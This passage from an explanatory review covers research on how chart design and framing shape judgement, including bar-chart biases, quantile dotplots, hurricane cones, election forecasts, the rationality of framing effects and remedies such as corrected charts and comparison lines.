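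Eckles gives an example from a 1992 article by Hand in which the two quantities lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a treatment affects three equally common types of patient as follows, where higher scores are better.

| Patient type | Score without treatment | Score with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 |

Two of the three types benefit, but a random treated patient does better than a random untreated one in only three of the nine possible pairings, so the probability of superiority is a third. Neither figure is enough to judge whether the treatment is worthwhile, because type A loses 5 points while the others gain 1 each.

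The boulder game avoids this problem because the prize depends on beating an opponent, which is what the probability of superiority measures. A school authority choosing a course for thousands of students would care more about the average gain, so the confidence interval would be more useful to it. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the boulder paper, commented on Eckles's post that the importance of variation depends on the decision and its stakes. Researchers therefore need a formal standard for each decision before they can call a response to a chart an error.

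Eckles also notes that Zhang and colleagues adapted one of their examples from an experiment on violent video games with only weak evidence of any effect (p = 0.03, for one of several measures). A chart of individual outcomes alone would not show this weakness. The best general solution is therefore to plot individual results alongside the average and its interval where possible, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

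### Bars that represent averages

Bars also distort judgement when they represent averages. In 2012 Newman and Scholl found that people think a value inside a bar is more likely to belong to the data than a value outside it that is equally far from the average. They called this the within-the-bar bias. It probably occurs because a bar looks like a solid object that contains things, although the average is at its tip and the data lie on both sides of it.

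Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues (2018), in *Biasing and Debiasing Health Decisions with Bar Graphs*, showed that the bias can affect medical choices. They told 458 students in Spain to imagine that their blood glucose had started the week at an ideal level and that the average change since then was zero. The students could choose a treatment to raise or lower their glucose slightly. Some saw the zero average as the tip of a bar rising from the bottom of the chart, some as the tip of a bar hanging from the top, and some only in numbers. Compared with the numbers-only group, students who saw a rising bar leaned towards raising their glucose (d = 0.38) and those who saw a hanging bar leaned towards lowering it (d = 0.52).

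The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 818 US adults, although the effect was much larger for hanging bars (0.91) than for rising ones (0.23). Error bars did not reliably reduce the bias in either experiment. *Estimating Bar Graph Averages* also found that adding confidence intervals didn't help.

In the third experiment, 611 US adults saw figures on added sugar from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Women aged 20 to 39 consumed an average of 275 kilocalories of it a day. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that a woman of this age had consumed about 125 or about 425 kilocalories, both 150 from the average.

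| Format | Rating for 125 kcal | Rating for 425 kcal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 5.26 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Dots | 4.41 | 2.72 | 1.69 |
| Table | 4.25 | 3.01 | 1.24 |

The table is the right baseline because people who saw it instead of a graph also thought the lower value was more likely. They may have been right, since nobody eats less than zero sugar and a few people eat a great deal, so the average is higher than what most people eat. Bars increased this difference by 1.4 points, and replacing them with dots removed about two-thirds of that increase. Dots therefore reduce the bias considerably, but this experiment doesn't show that they eliminate it.

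More graph-literate people were more biased by the bars in the second and third experiments. Okan and colleagues suggest that less graph-literate readers may pay less attention to the axis, and the bias can arise only if a reader connects the bar with the values beside it. People preferred the bar chart to the dots or the table.

The average bias may conceal a large error by a minority. *The Uniformity Fallacy* reports that when people drew the data they thought lay behind a bar graph of averages, one in five treated the average as the data's outer limit, as if the bar showed a count. One in three drew the data spread roughly evenly over the whole range. If a fifth of participants in the sugar experiment had rated the value inside the bar 7 and the value outside it 1, and everyone else had answered like the table group, the average difference would have been about 2.2, which would account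 for about two-thirds of the bias the bars added. Reimann's poster abstract in *Perception of means in bar charts* reports the bias without the outer-limit error, so that error is unlikely to be the only cause.

In *The Paradox of Certainty*, people estimated averages least accurately from bar graphs, often because they took the middle of the bar for the average. Their estimates were better with dots, but the researchers warn that a dot on its own may make the data look too certain.

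In experiments in *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022), readers who saw only a dot for each social group's average agreed more strongly that differences between groups came from their members' personal characteristics than readers who saw prediction intervals. A dot chart can therefore avoid the within-the-bar bias and still encourage stereotyping if it leaves out the variation within each group.

### Displays of a whole distribution

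An interval shows two end points but not where between them the values are most likely. A density plot shows this with a curve that is higher over more likely values, but readers have to judge areas under the curve to get a probability. A quantile dotplot replaces the curve with stacked dots that each represent an equal share of the probability. If a plot of a bus's arrival time has 20 dots, each stands for 5%, so a reader who counts 3 dots before 8:10 can tell that the bus has about a 15% chance of coming before then.

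*MetaExplorer* (2023), a paper on a tool for combining studies, cites several experiments in which people made better statistical judgements with quantile dotplots than with intervals. The clearest results on decisions come from a 2018 experiment by Michael Fernandes and colleagues, in which people decided when to catch a bus and their pay depended on the outcome. With 50-dot quantile dotplots, they earned on average 97% of what the best possible decisions would have earned, 5 percentage points more than with no information on uncertainty (95% interval 2 to 8). Their earnings also varied less from one decision to the next. Cumulative probability charts, which show the chance that the bus has come by a given time, did nearly as well.

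The 5-point gain is useful but modest, because people who saw only a single predicted time already earned about 92%. Dotplots might help more where mistakes have worse consequences, but this experiment can't show that.

Hypothetical outcome plots also let readers estimate a probability by counting frames. For the two courses, each frame would show one student from each, and the student from the new course would be ahead in about 57 frames out of 100. But at the 2.5 frames per second that Hofman and colleagues used, 100 frames take 40 seconds, and by chance the new course could lead in anywhere from about 47 to 67 of them. A viewer who watches for less than a minute may not be able to tell a 57% chance from an even one. In the boulder game, the animations did no better than prediction intervals, which readers can take in at once.

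*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared intervals, animations, density plots and quantile dotplots, each with and without a mark for the average. The mark slightly biased people's estimates of effects and their decisions. When averages are marked, people can easily judge an effect by the distance between the two marks and ignore the spread around them. The designs that led to the least biased estimates did not lead to the best decisions, so a test of how well people read a chart may not identify the best chart for making a choice.

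Designers can also show uncertainty by blurring or fading the mark itself. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* describes a study of teachers reading test scores. Most of the teachers found blur and colour shading confusing, and these formats either had no effect on their decisions or made their interpretation worse.

### Ranges around a stated risk

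A probability can be uncertain too. A doctor might tell a patient that her risk is 7%, or that it is somewhere between 4% and 10%. Ancker and colleagues' review, Making Numbers Meaningful, includes 12 findings of moderate or high credibility that compare a single figure with a range or distribution, in numbers or in a graph. In five, showing the uncertainty made the probability seem larger or more worrying, and the other seven showed no difference.

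None of the findings went in the opposite direction, so the reviewers' written rule seems to allow a moderate grade. They instead call the evidence insufficient because it is inconsistent. One experiment raised worry without raising the perceived chance, and another did the reverse.

Explaining uncertainty in words, such as by adding that nobody can predict an individual's future, made no difference in three findings, which the reviewers rate as weak evidence. In one experiment, a wide confidence interval made a chance seem larger, but a narrow one did not. Readers may focus on the upper end of a wide range, though one finding is too little to establish this. A designer who shows a range around a risk can't yet be sure whether it will alarm readers, but has little reason to expect it to reassure them.

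### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center maps each storm with a widening white cone that shows where the storm's centre is likely to go. Under the method the Center has long used, forecasters draw a circle around each predicted position, large enough to contain two-thirds of the forecast errors of the previous five years, and join the circles. The storm's centre stays inside the cone throughout the forecast only about 60% to 70% of the time. Because the circles depend on past errors, every storm in the same ocean basin gets circles of the same sizes that season, however hard it is to predict.

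The cone doesn't show the storm's size, and dangerous winds, rain and flooding often extend beyond it. But because the cone widens along the track, it looks like a growing storm. In experiments by Ian Ruginski, Lace Padilla and colleagues, people used different versions of the map to estimate a hurricane's damage to an oil platform. Those who saw the cone were more likely to think the hurricane would grow than those who saw possible tracks drawn as separate lines.

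The lines caused a different error. People expected more damage when a line happened to pass through the platform, although each line was only one sample of the storm's possible paths. A designer would have to decide which error is less harmful.

Many older hurricane maps also drew a line down the middle of the forecast cone. In August 2004 the line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa, Florida, but the storm turned early and came ashore well to the south, near Punta Gorda. The landfall surprised many residents, although it was inside the cone and the area was under a hurricane warning. Kenneth Broad and colleagues studied how the public used the cone that season and found that people often focused on the line and overlooked the uncertainty around it. People do the same when they look at two marked averages and disregard their spread.

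### Election forecasts

Forecasters can report the same election forecast as an expected share of the vote or as a chance of winning. Suppose a candidate in a two-way race is forecast to get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The candidate needs more than 50% to win, and 50% is one standard deviation below the forecast, so the chance of winning is about 84%. If the standard deviation were 1 point, the chance would be 98%, and if it were 4 points, 69%. "52% of the vote" suggests a close race and "84% to win" a safe one, although both come from the same distribution.

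A vote share and a win probability are not strictly equivalent, because a reader needs the standard deviation to convert one to the other. Choosing between a win probability and a vote share with a margin of error is therefore close to equivalence framing, but a vote share alone leaves out the uncertainty that the win probability includes.

Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) that people who saw a win probability were more certain about who would win than people who saw the expected vote share. Many misunderstood the probability, sometimes taking it for a share of the vote. In a game where players paid to vote and earned money if their side won, they voted less when the forecast gave one side better odds. Americans who expected a decisive result in 2016 were also less likely to report voting. The researchers raised the possibility that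 forecasts of a Clinton victory had contributed to her defeat.

The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence for an effect on real elections. The researchers assigned forecasts at random in the experiments but not in 2016, and people who expect an easy win may differ from others in many ways. A game with a small cash cost also leaves out civic duty, habit and campaigning.

In a response to the wider debate that year, Andrew Gelman, Jessica Hullman and colleagues noted that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to easily check whether events given an 84% chance happen 84% of the time. Even a display that conveys the forecast perfectly may therefore give readers an inaccurate probability.

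During the 2022 US midterms, researchers led by Fumeng Yang built a website with forecasts of the elections for governor and showed 1,327 people from 15 states one of four displays: a single quantile dotplot, a pair of them, a pair of intervals, or an animated dotplot in which balls drop through pegs. The forecasts heightened people's emotions, increased their trust and slightly changed their intentions to take part in the election. The paired intervals had the strongest effects overall. Supporters of the two parties reacted differently, especially when the forecast favoured a Republican. The small change in intentions makes a large effect on turnout less plausible, although people don't always act on their intentions.

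In a related 2024 paper, *In Dice We Trust*, Yang and colleagues showed people simulated presidential forecasts, some of which favoured the candidate who lost. Text summaries and quantile dotplots kept people's trust highest over time. Correcting the stated probabilities for the way people tend to misread them had little or no effect.

Readers can misunderstand an even forecast as well as a lopsided one. In the 2024 presidential election, Nate Silver's final model had Kamala Harris winning 40,012 of 80,000 simulated elections, or about 50%. Donald Trump then won all seven main swing states. A reader who took "50%" to mean a nearly tied electoral college would have thought the forecast wrong, but polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states, so a sweep by one side or the other was always likely. Unlike the win probability, a histogram of the simulated electoral votes could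 have shown this.

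## When a shift in judgement is a mistake

If someone likes a driving instructor better after seeing 85% in red than after seeing 15% in red, something besides the number has influenced their judgement. Psychologists disagree about whether this is a mistake.

### The argument for irrationality

Two frames of the same facts give readers the same evidence, so if evidence alone should settle a judgement, both frames should lead to the same one. When randomly assigned groups answer differently, at least some people must then have given an answer that the facts don't support. We can't tell from the difference alone which group is wrong, and both might be.

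The main premise for calling a shift in judgement a mistake is the invariance principle. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that this principle depends on two unstated assumptions: that a rational person's preferences are complete, and that the choice of frame carries no relevant information.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Adding one cent to either option would break an exact tie, so a person with complete preferences nearly always has a single best option. In those cases, if two frames lead to different choices, one choice must be worse. But people's values are often vaguer. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price in mind. If one frame leads her to offer $12 and another $18, neither offer conflicts with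 her values.

The same reply could also apply to the toothpaste buyers, who offered a premium of $1.65 when they saw ordinary bars and $0.83 when they saw stacked bars. Both offers are reasonable if halving the risk of gum disease is worth somewhere between 50 cents and $2 to a shopper.

Two choices that are harmless separately can be costly together. Suppose someone takes a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and then takes a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. She ends up with a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices would have given her a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people make such pairs of choices. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this is an error but doubt that such carefully balanced choices are common outside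 the laboratory.

A wrong answer to a factual question is also a mistake, even if the person's values are vague. For example, some players of the boulder game overestimated their chance of winning.

### What a speaker's choice of frame reveals

The other assumption fails if speakers choose their frames for a reason. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two frames information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. "85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent but may not be information equivalent.

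Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, suggest why researchers overlooked the difference. Anyone who knows that 85% survive can work out that 15% die. But an experimenter has to state the fact in words, and a participant may draw different conclusions when told that 85% "survive" than when told that 15% "die".

Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of new treatments are better than the standard one and half are worse. Doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 50% of the worse ones, and the mortality rate for the rest. Of every 100 new treatments, they describe 40 better ones and 25 worse ones by survival, so a patient who hears a survival rate should put the chance that the treatment is better at 40/65, or 62%. They describe 10 better ones and 25 worse ones by mortality, so a patient who hears a mortality rate should put the chance at 10/35,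 or 29%. A patient who ignored the wording would be ignoring evidence about the treatment.

Speakers do choose frames in this way. McKenzie and Nelson found in 2003 that people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had been full before. Sher and McKenzie asked people to report a research team's results to a manager, and they were more likely to report the number of successes if the team's record was impressive than if it was poor. In an earlier experiment, people playing managers gave more money to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50, which fits how people usually choose between these descriptions.

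Listeners also draw information from a speaker's choice of words. McKenzie and Nelson's participants read that the amount of water in a glass had changed and that someone then described the glass as half empty or half full. More of them inferred that the glass had been full when it was described as "half empty". In a medical version, people were more likely to think that an old treatment had a lower survival rate when the new one had a "50% survival rate" than when it had a "50% mortality rate".

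Sher and McKenzie tested the same inference through behaviour. They gave each person a full cup and an empty cup, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full. Participants did not know what the experiment was about, so this result is hard to attribute to them guessing what the researchers wanted.

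These experiments show that people draw inferences from frames, but not that the inferences cause framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that tested this. In one group, people who read that a basketball player "made 40% of shots" rated him as more valuable than people who read that he "missed 60% of shots". A second group estimated how a typical player performs, and gave lower figures after reading "made". A third group read both percentages for the player, along with one person's estimate from the second group, and rated him as more valuable when the estimate came from someone who had read "made". The inference alone was therefore enough to reproduce the effect.

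In a follow-up, people who knew more about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect when judging the player, but the usual effect when judging a medical treatment. Presumably they already knew how often a typical player scores. The result fits the inference account better than the idea that experts resist framing in general.

Levin and his colleagues attributed such effects to the pleasant associations of words like "lean". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with an account in which shoppers infer from "75% lean" that ground beef is typically less lean, and sensibly adjust their opinion. Both accounts could be partly right. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the inference account has not explained the disease problem. The word "saved" describes both the certain programme and the gamble, so it is unclear why people would take it as a recommendation of the certain one.

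### Whether a chart's design carries information

A chart-maker also chooses between versions, so colour, axis range and titles might carry information too. Officials may draw deaths in dark red because they find the number alarming, and a reader who infers this has learned something true. To show that a reader's shift in judgement is justified, researchers would need evidence that designers' choices depend on something relevant and that readers infer it correctly. McKenzie and colleagues' examples of leakage include active and passive sentences and the choice between "6" and "half a dozen", but no charts.

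Chart experiments have tested parts of the idea. Readers could often tell from titles and annotations which side the author favoured. It is less clear that titles reveal their authors' views, since the slanted titles people wrote for the refugee and defence charts favoured their own side only slightly more often than the other. The students who rated scholarships showed no sign of drawing such an inference from the axes, which is some evidence against leakage as the explanation for axis effects. The colour experiments on pie charts and election bars measured only readers' judgements, not what they inferred about the designer.

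Chart design may also be a weaker signal than words, because charting software often sets the axis range and colours, which then don't reflect the designer's views. A signal is uninformative if the sender never varies it. If every doctor in the example quoted survival rates for every treatment, hearing a survival rate would leave the chance of a better treatment at 50%. If a company always highlights its product's benefits, readers who think more highly of the product because of the highlighting are making a mistake.

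### "At least 200 people"

Some researchers question whether the two versions of the disease problem give the same facts. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will. On these readings, the certain programme saves between 200 and 600 people under the first description and between 0 and 200 under the second. Someone who prefers it only when it is described in terms of lives saved is then choosing sensibly.

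David Mandel tested this in 2014 with a version concerning 600 people in a war-torn region. After choosing, participants said how they had understood the number in the certain option. Mandel (2015) summarises the results in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*.

| Description of the certain option | "At least" | "Exactly" | "At most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording, which mentions only the saved or only the dead | 64% | 30% | 6% |
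| Full wording, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" | 24% | 59% | 17% |

With the usual wording, only people who reported an "at least" reading showed a framing effect. The effect disappeared when both options were fully worded. But Mandel did not assign the readings at random, and people reported them only after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. The change in wording is better evidence because Mandel controlled it.

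A direct test is to add the word "exactly". In another of Mandel's experiments, 58% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people and 26% when it was described as 400 deaths. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each group the reduction was not significant (p = 0.293). In the blog post *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong framing effect with "exactly" (p < 0.001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn ran the problem with "exactly" on 250 of his students over two years, and the figures were 63% and 25%.

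The "at least" reading therefore explains at most part of the effect. McKenzie and colleagues add that it is implausible for gambles about money, where framing effects also occur. Full wording seems to narrow the gap more than "exactly" does, since it cut the gap to about ten points in DeKay's experiment. This is probably because it also mentions both the good and the bad outcome. To explain the remaining gap, DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved". A model built on this idea fitted his data well, but he had not planned it in advance.

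A chart that draws all 600 people should remove the "at least" reading. If an icon array shows 200 coloured figures labelled "saved" and 400 grey ones labelled "die", the reader can't suppose that some of the 400 might also survive. Mandel's explanation for the effect of full wording, that a speaker who accounts for everyone probably means the numbers exactly, applies here too. The grey figures need a label because a reader might otherwise take them for people whose fate is unknown. This prediction comes from experiments that used only words. If a framing effect survived such a chart, ambiguity about the number could not justify it.

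### When no single reading is correct

These arguments all concern frames that are meant to be equivalent. Druckman (2001), in *Implications of Framing Effects*, quotes the sociologist Todd Gitlin's broader definition of frames as "principles of selection, emphasis, and presentation". Many chart choices fit this definition, such as whether to show refugees by number or by share of population, or whether to draw an epidemic on a scale that shows amounts or one that shows growth rates.

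Kühberger notes that researchers do not treat the effects of emphasis frames as irrational. In the student election, for example, the data supported both a prediction based on Blue's lead and one based on Green's rise. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that people can rationally respond differently even to descriptions they know to be equivalent. His example is Agamemnon, who can see the killing of his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murder, and each description gives him a different reason to act. Kühberger finds this harder to defend when the descriptions differ only in which outcome they mention, as with a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure.

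Emphasis can still leave a reader with a false belief. People who saw only the coloured icons for a disease gave fewer correct answers about how many in 1,000 would catch it. Those answers can be marked right or wrong, even though there is no correct level of concern about the disease. Researchers can therefore test an emphasis frame by asking factual questions or by giving people a decision with results that can be scored.

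### The rational-agent benchmark

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, provide a standard for scored decisions. They compare participants with an imaginary person who makes the best possible use of whatever information is available. They calculate this person's average payoff without the chart, which they call the rational baseline, and with it, which they call the rational benchmark. A reader's performance is then the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

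Score = (observed payoff − best payoff without the chart) / (best payoff with the chart − best payoff without it)

Suppose people earn one point for correctly guessing which of two treatments works better. Without a chart, the best they can average is 0.5 points. Someone who uses the chart perfectly averages 0.8, and participants average 0.71. Their score is (0.71 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.7, so they achieved 70% of the improvement the chart made possible. Dividing 0.71 by 0.8 would give 89%, which overstates how much they learned because someone guessing blindly would get 63%. Payoffs below the baseline count as zero, since they give no evidence that people learned from the chart.

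Working out the two reference payoffs takes more effort when the data vary. In Wu and colleagues' example, a manager must decide whether to salt a car park. The manager loses 100 points for failing to salt on a freezing night and 10 for salting on a night that doesn't freeze. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees.

| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Average score without salt | Average score with salt |
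|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.62% | −0.62 | −9.94 |
| 3°C | 4.78% | −4.78 | −9.52 |
| 4°C | 10.56% | −10.56 | −8.94 |
| 5°C | 15.87% | −15.87 | −8.41 |

A manager who can't see the spread does best by never salting, which gives an average score of −7.96 points a night. One who can see it should salt only when the standard deviation is 4 or 5 degrees, which raises the average to −5.69. A chart that shows the spread can therefore improve the average by 2.27 points a night, while a chart that shows only the 5°C forecast can't improve it at all.

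### What the benchmark showed about earlier experiments

Wu and colleagues applied the method to two award-winning experiments. One was the bus experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people using 50-dot quantile dotplots earned 97% of what the best decisions would have earned. Each person had one of three payoff schemes, and under any of them they could ignore the chart, always go to the stop at the same time, and still earn over 90% of the maximum. The last column of the table applies the formula to someone who earned exactly 97% of the best payoff.

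| Payoff scheme | Best payoff ignoring the chart (coins) | Best payoff using it (coins) | Share of the best earned by ignoring it | Score for earning 97% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,078.7 | 1,171.8 | 92.1% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 767.5 | 852.0 | 90.1% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1,850.2 | 1,919.4 | 96.4% | 0.17 |

The same 97% could therefore reflect good use of the chart or very little use of it. People also had little reason to study it, because perfect use raised their total pay by less than 10%. When Wu and colleagues estimated average payoffs over all trials, the 50-dot plots ranked fourth, fourth and eighth under the three schemes, and short text descriptions came first. They could not reproduce the original payoffs exactly, so the new ranking is uncertain too.

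In the other experiment, Kale and colleagues asked people whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports game. Making the same choice every time would earn an average of 1.57 million game dollars a round, and using the chart perfectly would earn 1.77 million. Participants earned more than the first amount and came fairly close to the second. They also estimated the probability that the team would score higher with the new player than without, and decisions based on these estimates would have earned less than their actual decisions did.

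Wu and colleagues then checked whether people's estimates could still be used to tell strong cases from weak ones. If people say "60%" when the truth is about 80%, anyone who knows this can correct the estimate and use it. After this correction, the estimates would have supported much better decisions. People had taken in much of the information but had trouble expressing it as that probability. A framing effect on a stated probability may therefore not mean that people will decide badly.

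The benchmark also lets us identify the worse of two frames, which isn't possible with the invariance argument. If two charts contain the same information, they have the same baseline and benchmark, and the one with the lower score is worse for readers making that decision.

### Worry and severity

The benchmark needs data that vary from case to case. If everyone sees the same numbers once, an ideal participant who knows the design learns nothing from the chart, and the two reference payoffs are equal. The benchmark therefore can't be used for experiments like the one in which the driving instructor's pass rate was always 85%. Assuming that the ideal participant knows the design can also produce odd results. In the bus experiment, a chart showing only the average arrival time counted as fully informative, because each average belonged to just one distribution. A real passenger would have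 had to learn the whole set of distributions to use the chart that way.

The benchmark also works only for questions that have a right answer. Wu and colleagues exclude studies that ask whether a chart made people angry, excited or sad, and the same reasoning excludes most ratings of worry and severity. No rating from 1 to 5 is the correct one for the severity of a 12.5-point rise, so the benchmark can't show whether a truncated axis makes ratings too high or a full axis makes them too low.

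For such ratings, Kahneman suggested a more lenient test, in which people see both versions and decide for themselves whether the differences justify different responses. He and Tversky believed that people who showed framing effects wished they hadn't, but reported no data on this. Deborah Frisch collected some in 1993. Of the people who switched choices in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same.

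McKenzie and colleagues report similar disagreement in experiments they have not yet published in full. In one, participants read that a doctor could say either that 80% of patients are cured or that 20% remain sick, and saw a pie chart of the results, meant to make it obvious that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half thought it would be in a patient's interest to let the doctor's wording influence her. In another, 45% of people rated the same ground beef differently when it was labelled "85% lean" than when it was labelled "15% fat". After the researchers pointed out that the beef was identical, only 15% of all participants changed a rating.

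These answers depend on how researchers explain the issue. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck that used another approach and got rather different results. The participants also judged wording rather than chart design. A comparable test for severity would show readers the same data side by side on a full and a truncated axis, and ask whether they still wanted to give different ratings.

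## Attempts to reduce framing effects by design, warnings and training

Some remedies change the chart itself. Colouring both outcomes probably weakens the effect of a sentence that mentions only one, and drawing everyone at risk makes small chances look smaller. A visible break near the base of a truncated bar did not reliably help. Others add something, such as a warning, a correction or a lesson. Readers depend on these when the chart's designer does not want to reduce a framing effect.

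### Warnings and lessons about truncated axes

The simplest remedy is to tell people what a truncated axis does. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found across five studies that truncation made differences between bars look larger, and that the effect persisted after people were taught about it. Even PhD students were affected, although those in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant than those in the humanities when they had no warning.

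Across the five studies, 83.5% of participants showed the effect. Truncation probably influences a smaller share of people, because someone it doesn't influence would still rate truncated graphs higher about half of the time by chance. If everyone it influences showed the effect, that share would be about two-thirds. An effect can persist and still shrink, so the result doesn't show that warnings are useless.

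Knowing about a truncated axis seems to be partly separate from the impression people get from the bars. Correll and colleagues similarly found that people who typed in the correct values from a truncated chart still rated the change as more severe.

*Misleading graphs in context* reports a more reassuring result, from an experiment with line graphs and a representative US sample. The story around a graph affected people's judgements more than where the axis started. Truncating the axis did distort their estimates of percentages, but mainly among people with low graph literacy. The researchers suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because they used lines instead of bars, but Correll and colleagues found that truncation had similar effects on both. The story is a likelier explanation, since the charts in Correll and colleagues' experiment had no topic.

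Lessons may work better when people make charts themselves. *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (2025), a survey of research on teaching people to read charts, describes an attempt to help students recognise deceptive charts, in which building charts helped them most. However, people who recognise a deceptive chart can still be misled by it, as the persistent truncation effect shows.

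### Corrected versions of misleading charts

Fact-checkers can also show readers a corrected version of a misleading chart. *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* (Wijnker, Burger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 130 people aged 16 to 25 from Dutch vocational education, a group that researchers rarely study. The misleading charts were bar charts with truncated axes, 3D pie charts, and icons scaled by height. An icon drawn twice as tall in the same proportions covers four times the area, so it exaggerates a doubling. Participants rated the difference between two values from 0 (very small) to 100 (very big).

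Corrected charts drew ratings 10 points lower than the misleading originals did. Keeping or removing the original colours and decoration in the correction made no significant difference.

The corrections probably removed less distortion than the 10-point drop in ratings suggests. Before correction, ratings were only 8.4 points higher for the misleading charts than for accurate versions. Ratings for the 3D pies also fell after correction, although those pies had not misled people. Everyone saw corrections, so there was no control group to show how much ratings would have fallen just from people judging the same subject again.

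The benefit was much smaller for charts people had not seen before. They still rated the misleading ones among these 6.0 points higher than accurate charts, an improvement of 2.4 points. Wijnker and colleagues interpret this as a small learning effect. But they compared estimates from two separate statistical models, and the two sets of charts had different subjects, so the gain could be due to chance.

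Ten other students thought aloud while they did the task. At first, many mentioned that an axis didn't start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. After the corrections, they spotted almost all of the truncated bars and called them misleading. One student, who by then was checking the numbers, said the picture still "influences you a lot".

The same team's earlier experiment, with 441 US adults, followed people for longer. Corrections to truncated bar charts lowered ratings by 12 points immediately, but by only 6 when people saw the misleading originals again a week later. An accurate redrawing worked best at first, but after a week it did no better than a visual cue, an explanation or a warning. People also gave lower ratings to accurate charts after the corrections, so some of the benefit may have come from people becoming more cautious about charts in general.

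*A Lie Reveals the Truth* (2019) tested interactive charts that let people switch between a truncated axis and a full one. Switching reduced the exaggeration caused by truncation only when people saw the full axis second. A website that opens with the full chart and lets readers zoom in may therefore leave them with the exaggerated impression, even though they can return to the full chart with one click.

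### Comparison lines and annotations

A correction usually arrives after a misleading chart has spread, and some of the first impression can remain after it. In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a remedy that is added before the chart is shared. Many websites let users plot a single country or company as a line and share the result. A "guardrail" is a set of faint comparison lines that the website adds automatically, so that nobody can share the chosen line alone.

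The researchers analysed answers from 487 people who saw charts of either COVID-19 infections or share prices. Each chart came with an exaggerated caption. In one, a colleague recommended a country's pandemic policy as "one of the most effective", although about 65% of countries had fewer infections per person. People estimated, from 0 to 100, how the country or company ranked among all the others.

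| Comparison lines | Effect on estimates of rank |
|---|---|
| The 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles | Smaller errors |
| Real countries or companies closest to those percentiles | Smaller errors |
| Typical members of five groups with similar trends | Smaller errors |
| Five picked at random | Smaller errors |
| Similar countries or companies, chosen by a language model | Inconsistent, and worse than no lines for COVID-19 |

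On average, the lines reduced errors by 5.3 points for COVID-19 and 3.25 points for shares. Lines chosen to give useful context reduced errors by 4.2 points more than random lines for shares, but their advantage for COVID-19 was not significant (p = 0.08).

Showing similar countries for context can also mislead. A country whose neighbours all did badly will look good beside them even if it ranks poorly in the world. The comparison is still reasonable for judging a government's policy, since neighbours face similar conditions.

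Nadib and colleagues also count higher trust as a benefit. People rated charts with comparison lines about half a point more trustworthy on a seven-point scale. But the captions were exaggerated, so it is unclear whether readers should have trusted the charts more. They may sensibly have trusted the chart more and the caption less, but they rated only the chart. In the COVID-19 charts, lines for similar countries raised trust more than random lines did, but made estimates of rank worse.

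Annotations can direct readers to a problem in a chart. In *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced Text-Visualization Integration on Combating Misinformation* (2022), researchers edited three online articles to include a truncated axis, an upside-down axis, or a contradiction between the text and the chart. They then linked passages of text to the matching parts of the chart and added annotations. Among 222 participants, the links and annotations made readers more likely to notice the misinformation and lowered the credibility of the text or chart, but most people still noticed nothing wrong.

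### Interactive and animated graphics

Designers sometimes hope that animation or interaction will help people understand a probability. Of the 181 studies in the Making Numbers Meaningful review that tested graphics of health probabilities, only 24 used either. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* groups these by the designers' goals.

| Aim | Example | Result compared with a static graphic |
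|---|---|---|
| Let people experience the chance | A spinner, or squares that people click to find who is affected | No improvement in knowledge, recall or perceived risk |
| Show that chance is random | Icons that move or appear in scattered positions | No improvement, and worse performance in one study |
| Direct attention step by step | Groups of icons highlighted in turn | No clear improvement; one exception had only 36 students |
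| Make people think more deeply | Drawing a graph or adjusting a bar | Little improvement, and poorer choice of treatment in one study |

Some experiments found that animations improved knowledge, but they compared animations with numbers alone, so the advantage may have come from having any picture. The reviewers suggest that movement can distract people from judging the size of the probability, though they accept that researchers may not yet have tested the best designs.

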